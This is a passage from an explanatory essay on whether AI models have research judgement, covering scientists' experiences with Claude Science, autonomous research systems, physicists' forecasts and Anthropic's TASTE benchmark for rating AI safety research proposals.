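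The study tested three language models, none of which were reasoning models, the kind trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Science News notes that nobody yet knows how agents built on reasoning models would do. The strongest agents of autumn 2026 use them, so the study's figures are a poor guide to how those agents perform. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that reasoning models differ from other models as much as they seem to, because models can produce sound steps with a wrong answer, or learn to give right answers from examples with nonsense steps.

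Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments are more recent, though in a different field. The older reasoning model o1 often kept its first solution and only adjusted the settings. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs found an improvement after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Newer models therefore gain more from their later experiments, which would be hard to do if they ignored the earlier ones. Even so, Fable 5.1 rarely dropped an idea while an experiment was running. When it cancelled an experiment, the reason was usually a bug.

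### What early users of Claude Science found

Anthropic announced Claude Science, its workbench for researchers, on 30 June 2026. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists who had tried it. All three planned to keep using it, and their main criticism was about judgement.

Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses it to analyse genetic data on a type of brain cancer. It searches obscure databases for supporting evidence, then suggests what to analyse next and why. Francis said that its list very often contains the top three ideas he already has in mind, plus a couple he hadn't thought of. This is good evidence of tactical taste, but Francis also said that not all the suggestions are fruitful, and he can tell which ones to drop.

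Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle uses it mainly to write literature reviews. A good reviewer considers both how many papers support an idea and how reliable each one is. Lecoq could get the model to do this to some extent by telling it to, but he thought it needed more work. Scientists learn to question data, which he described as "doubting the next token", in a way he doesn't yet see in AI.

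Some of the trouble may come from how people operate the model. Early testers asked for a button that makes the system review its own work sceptically, and Francis said that accuracy improved noticeably once they had it. The model could evidently find some of its mistakes but didn't check for them until prompted. Francis and Lecoq both got early access from Anthropic, and three people are too few to represent scientists in general.

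### Systems that run the whole research cycle

If models already had good research judgement, there would be little reason to supervise them as closely as Schwartz does. Several groups have built systems in the hope that models have this judgement. Schwartz lists three such systems in his paper on BootLoops, and they differ in how they get feedback on their results.

FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, found new constructions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The judgement comes from the program, so this approach works only on problems where someone can write a scoring program. The AI Scientist works on machine learning, where it can test by experiment whether one method beats another, but not whether a better method was needed.

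Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed ripasudil as a drug for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, and laboratory experiments then supported the choice. People had chosen the disease and did the laboratory work. Ripasudil was already used in Japan for glaucoma, another eye disease, so Robin had connected a known drug with a known problem. This is much the same kind of success that Schwartz looks for from AI under supervision.

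The copies of Claude on the Hawking–Page problem are a later example of agents working largely alone, and they too had a question from people and known results to check against. Autonomy seems to have the fewest drawbacks under those conditions. When the value of an answer is in doubt, supervision helps because a specialist can redirect the work halfway through, as O'Dwyer and Desai did. With an autonomous system, it may not become clear that the result is dull until the paper is written. But specialists have little time, and an autonomous system can try a thousand ideas while a specialist reads one draft.

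The programs in BootLoops don't depend on this choice. Schwartz points out that they also run inside commercial harnesses such as Claude Science and OpenAI's Codex. If models learned to choose good problems, someone could give the same toolkit to an autonomous system and leave the specialists out.

### Forecasts

Two speakers who disagreed about almost everything else thought this might happen within ten years. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports on the March session in Denver where Schwartz spoke to early-career physicists. Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence in five years. He measured a model's intelligence by its number of parameters, which he said grows about tenfold a year, while people "are not growing much smarter".

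Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, objected that asking questions is the essence of good physics and that so far only people do it. He argued that a language model gives the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists do their best work when they give a different one. Yet he and Schwartz separately predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions in the next decade.

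An opponent's agreement gives Schwartz's forecast some support, but his own reasoning for it is weak. Growing tenfold each year for five years would make models 100,000 times larger, but nobody knows how size affects a model's sense of which questions are worth asking. His October essay weakens the reasoning further, because greater ability alone doesn't remove an impedance mismatch.

Jaffe and Sherburn show how much a forecast can depend on research taste by putting the rate of improvement they measured into an existing model of AI progress. The probability that better taste alone keeps speeding up AI research rose from 51% to 88%, and the median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They had to assume that models improve at choosing problems as fast as they improve at choosing experiments,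 which nobody has measured.

Forecasts that models won't improve have a poor record too, at least on fully stated problems. In about May 2026, Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind *TheoPhysEval*, tried one of his own unpublished problems on a leading model, which got it wrong. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that by September the best models solved about 60% of the problems Raju and his colleague had collected. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 a month later. Von Hippel had heard well-informed people predict superintelligence within a few years, and others predict just as confidently that language models were close to their limits. He set his nine-loop challenge partly because he couldn't tell who was right.

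### What training for judgement would need

Models have improved quickly at solving stated problems, partly because a program can check the answers. To train them the same way to ask good questions, developers would need a signal for whether a question was worth asking, and that signal has to come from people.

Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and experienced researchers rated them. At first the raters' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The organisers then let the raters discuss and revise their scores, and kept only the scores the raters felt sure about, which raised agreement to 68%. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's choices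 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, agreed with those choices 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest.

A reader who commented on *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* questioned this apparent human lead. The reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their views before settling on them, and that without discussion they did no better than chance. The reply conceded both points, but argued that varying a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to give it extra time to think. The objection is still strong, because the result compares people who had talked to one another with a model working alone, and discussion may be most of what makes human judgement reliable here, as Collins would expect.

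Such weak agreement is a problem for training. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher recognises it 62% of the time. Two researchers working independently will agree on 53% of the pairs. A majority vote would need about 45 researchers to pick the better proposal 95% of the time, and even that fails if they share a bias.

Experts' opinions are also only a substitute for the results of doing the research, which can take years. Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in less than a year, so several newer models would be out before anyone knew how one model's proposals had turned out. The results would still be useful for training a successor, but they would cover only the questions somebody pursued, and research on a good question can fail because the equipment broke or the funding ran out.

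Developers could avoid the delay by training models on past research, where the outcomes are already known. Jaffe and Sherburn note that most existing tests of research judgement draw on such material, either by having models rank finished papers or by comparing a model's ideas with later papers that became influential. But a model may already have read about the outcomes, and a paper's influence partly reflects fashion.

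A specialist's first reaction is quicker to collect. Schwartz's 400 candidate problems, each with a verdict from someone like O'Dwyer, would make a small but valuable set of examples, and a model trained on many such sets might have predicted the ecologists' lack of interest. It would also learn to prefer what specialists already like, just as a model trained on biologists' reactions in 1866 would have learned to ignore Mendel's work. That preference is close to the consensus that Ginsberg complained about.
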